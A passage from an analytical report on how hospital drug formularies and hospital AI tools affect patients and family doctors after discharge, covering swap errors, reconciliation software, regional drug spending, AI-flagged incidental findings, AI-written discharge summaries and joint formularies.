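A swapped drug was therefore 2.75 times as likely as another drug to be involved in an error at discharge (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 5.19). If the swaps caused the whole difference, the hospital had about one extra error for every 14 drugs it swapped. But statins made up 60% of the swapped drugs and only 26% of the others, and Wang and colleagues did not adjust for this.

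The researchers also judged errors from the charts without asking the doctors, so some of the changes may have been deliberate. They didn't study whether any patient was harmed. The study covered one hospital, where doctors had little electronic help. The computer warned them when a drug wasn't on the formulary but didn't suggest an equivalent dose. Pharmacists didn't routinely check the final list.

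A smaller German study found a similar problem on admission. *Development and evaluation of a computerised clinical decision support system* (Pruszydlo, Walk-Fritz and colleagues, 2012) describes a pilot in which 21% of 128 switches in 30 patients were wrong. Most of the mistakes were wrong doses or occurred when staff replaced a combination pill with separate drugs.

The researchers then built software for Heidelberg's university hospital that works out the switch automatically. In its final test it handled about 92% of 1,333 drugs and left the rest to staff, and a senior pharmacist found no wrong switches. But the researchers had excluded another 185 drugs because the paperwork was incomplete or inaccurate, and those may be the drugs most likely to be switched wrongly on a real ward. The software also couldn't switch patients back at discharge, which was an idea for a later version.

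### Whether electronic checks have cut the errors

Hospitals try to prevent these errors through medication reconciliation, comparing a patient's drug lists at each move and resolving any differences. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues tested software for this in Montreal with 3,491 patients (*Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, 2019). The software fetched a list of the drugs each patient had collected from pharmacies in the past three months and showed it beside the hospital's list, with similar drugs grouped. The doctor had to continue, change or stop every drug before issuing a discharge prescription. The hospital then faxed the prescription, with reasons for any changes, to the patient's own doctors and pharmacies.

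| Share of patients with | Usual care | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Any unexplained difference between home and discharge drugs | 56.0% | 26.4% |
| A home drug left out | 42.9% | 7.9% |
| Two similar drugs | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| An unexplained dose change of at least a quarter | 22.5% | 19.8% |
| Harm from a drug within 30 days | 4.0% | 4.6% |

The software greatly reduced the number of omitted and duplicated drugs but made no significant difference to doses or to harm. Some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping, because the software required doctors to give a reason for each change, while doctors on the other wards may have had reasons they didn't write down. The result on harm is imprecise. The trial randomised only four hospital units, and after adjustment the odds of harm with the software could have been anywhere from 67% lower to 48% higher.

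Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that many of the differences were harmless, or that pharmacists and family doctors corrected them in time. *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China* (2024) reported a similar result. At discharge, 66% of patients whose drugs a pharmacist had checked still had a discrepancy, compared with 80% of other patients, but readmissions did not change.

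Neither study counted the errors that formulary swaps cause. Good software probably now prevents many of the dropped and doubled drugs that Wang and colleagues found, but nobody seems to have repeated their comparison in a hospital that uses it. The Montreal results also give reason not to count every error on a discharge list as an injury.

### How a hospital's list changes spending outside

A hospital's choice of drugs can affect a whole region's drug bill, because patients often stay on the same drug after they go home, and a drug the hospital buys at a discount costs more outside it.

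*Patented Drug Extension Strategies on Healthcare Spending* (Vernaz, Haller and colleagues, 2013) studied this in Geneva, which has a single public hospital system. In October 2002 the hospital began switching patients on one type of stomach-acid drug to esomeprazole, a patented successor to omeprazole. By the following July, esomeprazole's share of the two drugs had risen from 5% to 36% in the prescriptions that hospital doctors wrote for patients to collect outside. Its share did not change significantly in other doctors' prescriptions. By the end of 2008, when cheap generic omeprazole had been on sale for more than five years, esomeprazole's share was 70% among hospital doctors and 41% among other doctors.

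Vernaz and colleagues estimated that, for eight such successors, the spread of the hospital's prescribing habits cost an extra €503,600 between 2000 and 2008, of which esomeprazole accounted for €330,300. The same effect can save money if the hospital lists a cheap drug. After the hospital adopted cetirizine, a generic allergy drug, its doctors prescribed the patented successor much less often than other doctors did, which saved about €7,700.

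The estimate assumes that without the list, hospital doctors would have prescribed like doctors elsewhere. That is doubtful for escitalopram, an antidepressant that accounts for another €192,300. The hospital switched its list to a cheaper generic, citalopram, in December 2003 but left doctors free to use escitalopram, so their preference for the newer drug probably had other causes too. The estimated extra cost was small, at about 0.3% of the €171.5 million spent on all these drugs outside the hospital.

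The Spanish hospital that dropped two of its four heparins had a better result, partly because it considered what the drugs cost in pharmacies. Enoxaparin, the only one it kept without restrictions, cost €2.32 a day in pharmacies, compared with €3.90 for bemiparin, one of the two it dropped. *Impact of removal and restriction of me-too medicines* reports that use outside the hospital immediately fell by 56% for bemiparin and 92% for the other dropped drug, while use of enoxaparin rose by 33%. Use of the fourth heparin, which the hospital had restricted, fell by 9%, although the restriction didn't apply outside the hospital.

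Over 21 months the change saved €477,317, nearly all of it outside the hospital, where 95% of the spending on heparins took place. A committee that considered only the hospital's own bill would have missed almost all of the saving. This doesn't happen with every drug. When the same hospital dropped an inhaler, Vázquez-Mourelle and colleagues found a significant effect outside the hospital only if they didn't adjust for the comparison area.

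### AI findings that nobody follows up

Patients take drugs home, but most hospital AI tools stay in the hospital and only their output leaves, such as a finding, a summary or a score. A hospital's choice of drug influences what family doctors prescribe. Its choice of AI tool may similarly influence what they buy, but no study seems to have measured this.

Image readers can find things that nobody was looking for. In *Worthwhile or Not?* (2025), researchers at a university hospital ran AI on routine brain scans to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Specialists identified 71 possible aneurysms, 67 of which the original reports had missed. The AI detected 63 of the 67. Of those 63, the specialists considered 14 certain, 15 likely and 34 unlikely. If a hospital used such a tool every day, somebody would have to decide what to do about each finding, often after the patient had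 gone home.

Doctors lose track of many unexpected findings even without AI. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2025), 45 of 94 such findings received no attention. American family doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* (2023) worried about nodules that a hospital finds but nobody reminds them to check.

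Patients with no reason to come back are at greatest risk. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* (2026) describes an 81-year-old woman with stomach cancer who was new to the hospital and went home without an appointment. None of the ten doctors in the study recognised the cancer on her scan. An AI tool might have spotted it, but the hospital would still have had to reach her by telephone.

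No published study appears to compare how often AI-flagged findings and other findings are followed up, so the size of the problem is unknown. If hospitals neglected AI-flagged findings as often as in the Covid-19 study, about 14 of the 29 certain or likely aneurysms would get no follow-up. Some patients with one of the 34 unlikely aneurysms might also have unnecessary further scans.

### Summaries that carry errors into other records

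The discharge summary tells the family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries written by doctors at a Dutch hospital with AI versions for the same patients. The AI versions came from an Epic tool that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. Two clinicians rated each summary without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written it, and nobody edited the AI's text beforehand.

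The AI's summaries and the doctors' had about the same total scores. The AI's were shorter and less complete, but about as accurate. Both reviewers said they would trust the AI's summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. They both rejected nine of the AI's summaries and none of the doctors'. Twenty of the AI's summaries had serious gaps, and nine of those lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition, which is the part a family doctor most needs.

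The reviewers noticed no invented facts. But they didn't have the full patient record, so they could have caught an implausible statement more easily than a false one that sounded reasonable. In normal use, hospital doctors have to review and edit the drafts. This should fill many of the gaps, though *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which deals with such edits, warns that clinicians can also add errors.

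A system tested at Imperial College Healthcare in London drafts the "plan and requested actions" section of the discharge summary, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026). The test set had only nine cases, too few to show how often the system would leave out something important.

Errors can also arise after the document reaches the family doctor. In 2025 a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to a summary in his GP record. The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

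The practice used Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, to process incoming documents. A staff member had noticed and corrected the mistake, but got distracted and saved the original version. The hospital could not have prevented this by choosing its own tools more carefully, because the practice had chosen this one.

One case can't show how common such errors are. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), from Guy's and St Thomas' in London, warns that small mistakes can persist or build up when staff reuse AI summaries in later documents. The concern is plausible, especially since the scribes tested in Ontario often recorded the wrong drug, but no study seems to have followed an AI error from one organisation's records to another's.

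Simple arithmetic suggests why the number of steps matters. Nine of the 292 Dutch summaries, or about 3%, lacked a management plan. If a hospital's tool lost the plan in 3% of cases and a GP practice's tool lost it in another 3% of the summaries it processed, the doctor would be without it in:

1 − 0.97² ≈ 6%

This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A human check at either step should lower the figure, but in the London case a check failed even though the checker spotted the mistake.

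### Scores and software that stop at the door

A risk score may mean little to a doctor outside the hospital that produced it. With the updated Epic sepsis model, for example, a score of 30 would be well above the threshold that catches 60% of cases at Michigan, but below the threshold that catches the same share at Emory. A family doctor who received a readmission risk score could not interpret it without knowing the hospital's threshold and what its staff do when a patient's score exceeds it.

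No published survey seems to have asked family doctors about AI scores. The nearest evidence is *GPs’ perceptions of unintelligible text or codes in discharge summaries* (Mikkelsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a January 2021 survey of 310 Danish doctors. Some of the text that confused them came from codes that hospital record systems add automatically. About 65% worried that unintelligible text or codes would make them miss something important, and 77% considered such text a threat to patient safety. Only 39% of the doctors invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

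The survey also suggests that hospitals can reduce the problem. Two Danish regions use the same record system, yet 95% of doctors in one saw a threat to safety, compared with 80% in the other. Mikkelsen and colleagues think differences in how the regions introduced and used the system could explain the gap.

Monitoring and dosing software creates a different gap. Suppose a hospital's software recalculates a patient's insulin dose several times a day from blood sugar readings. The patient goes home on the last dose, which suited hospital meals and an illness that is now improving, and nobody recalculates it. This is similar to the hospital forgetting to restart a drug, except that the family doctor may have no way to provide the missing recalculations.

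This example is an inference, as there seem to be no studies of patients who lost such software at discharge. But patients may lose it just when their treatment most needs monitoring. In the Montreal trial, each change to a patient's home drugs was associated with 5% higher odds of harm in the following month, and each new drug with 9% higher odds.

### Joint lists

For drugs, the obvious remedy is for hospitals and family doctors to use the same list. *Potential Savings of Harmonising Hospital and Community Formularies for Chronic Disease Medications* (Lapointe-Shaw, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) estimated what this could save in Ontario for patients aged 66 and over who started one of three types of drug after a hospital stay. If doctors had always chosen the cheapest suitable drug of each type, based on pharmacy prices, the province would have saved about 1.3 million Canadian dollars in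 a year, or 35%. For stomach-acid drugs, the saving would have been 47%.

In November 2018, the Sakata area introduced Japan's first regional formulary, a joint list of recommended drugs that doctors could depart from. Two years later, listed drugs made up 66% of the stomach-acid drugs that pharmacies there dispensed, up from 50%, according to *Impact of a local formulary on prescribing patterns and pharmaceutical expenditure* (Koike, Taguchi and colleagues, 2025). In the rest of the prefecture, the share rose only from 46% to 48%. The list had no clear effect on the drugs that clinics and hospitals themselves dispensed to outpatients.

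Neither study measured errors at discharge, but a shared list should reduce them because doctors would swap fewer drugs. A hospital could also avoid some swaps by letting patients use their own medicines, as UK hospitals often do. Shared lists have drawbacks too. When New Zealand began negotiating hospital and community contracts together, hospital pharmacists complained of lost access to some drugs, inferior products and occasional shortages, according to Lapointe-Shaw and colleagues.

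A joint AI list makes most sense for tools that write documents other organisations read. It adds little for tools that read images, since family doctors have no use for them. The Midlands contract for Heidi already covers both hospital trusts and GP practices, so the region could agree on one format for summaries and test whether follow-up plans reach the GP intact. But if the hospital and the practice use the same tool, they may miss the same mistakes. A practice that reads the hospital's letters with different software, or with none, has a better chance of noticing them.

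### Labels and responsibility for follow-up

In the London case, the false entry carried the words "generated by Annie AI", which helped the patient work out where the diabetes diagnosis had come from. The label did not stop the practice from saving the error or sending the invitation. Labels are therefore more useful for tracing mistakes than for preventing them.

A good label would name the tool and the person who approved the text, and give the tool's version and the date. If the supplier later found a fault in one version, a GP practice could search for every summary that version had drafted. The label has to stay with the text when somebody copies it into another record, and ordinary copying and pasting won't ensure that. The label could also add to the clutter that Danish doctors complain about, so a hospital could store the details as searchable data and print only a short sentence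 in the letter.

Family doctors need to know what to do more than they need to know which version of a model wrote the letter. Since 2019, Danish discharge summaries have included a box for recommended follow-up, and Mikkelsen and colleagues cite evidence that it helps doctors see which letters need action immediately. A hospital could use a similar box for AI output. It would write that the patient has a high risk of returning to hospital within a month and should see a nurse within a week, rather than give a readmission score of 30.

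Somebody also has to make sure the follow-up happens. *The FIND Program* (2023) describes a hospital team that tracks unexpected findings on scans after patients leave. The team can't reach everyone, and it may not know when a patient has had the follow-up scan at another hospital. For drugs, Tamblyn and colleagues point out that the only reconciliation programmes shown to reduce harm included pharmacist follow-up after discharge.

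An AI committee can require such follow-up as a condition of listing. Before it approves an image reader, it could ask who will contact patients about new findings, how many findings to expect each month, and whether that person has time to handle them. The hospital should include this person's salary in the cost of the tool. If it can't afford the salary, it could limit the tool to inpatients whose doctors will see the result before discharge, or to clinic patients who already have another appointment.
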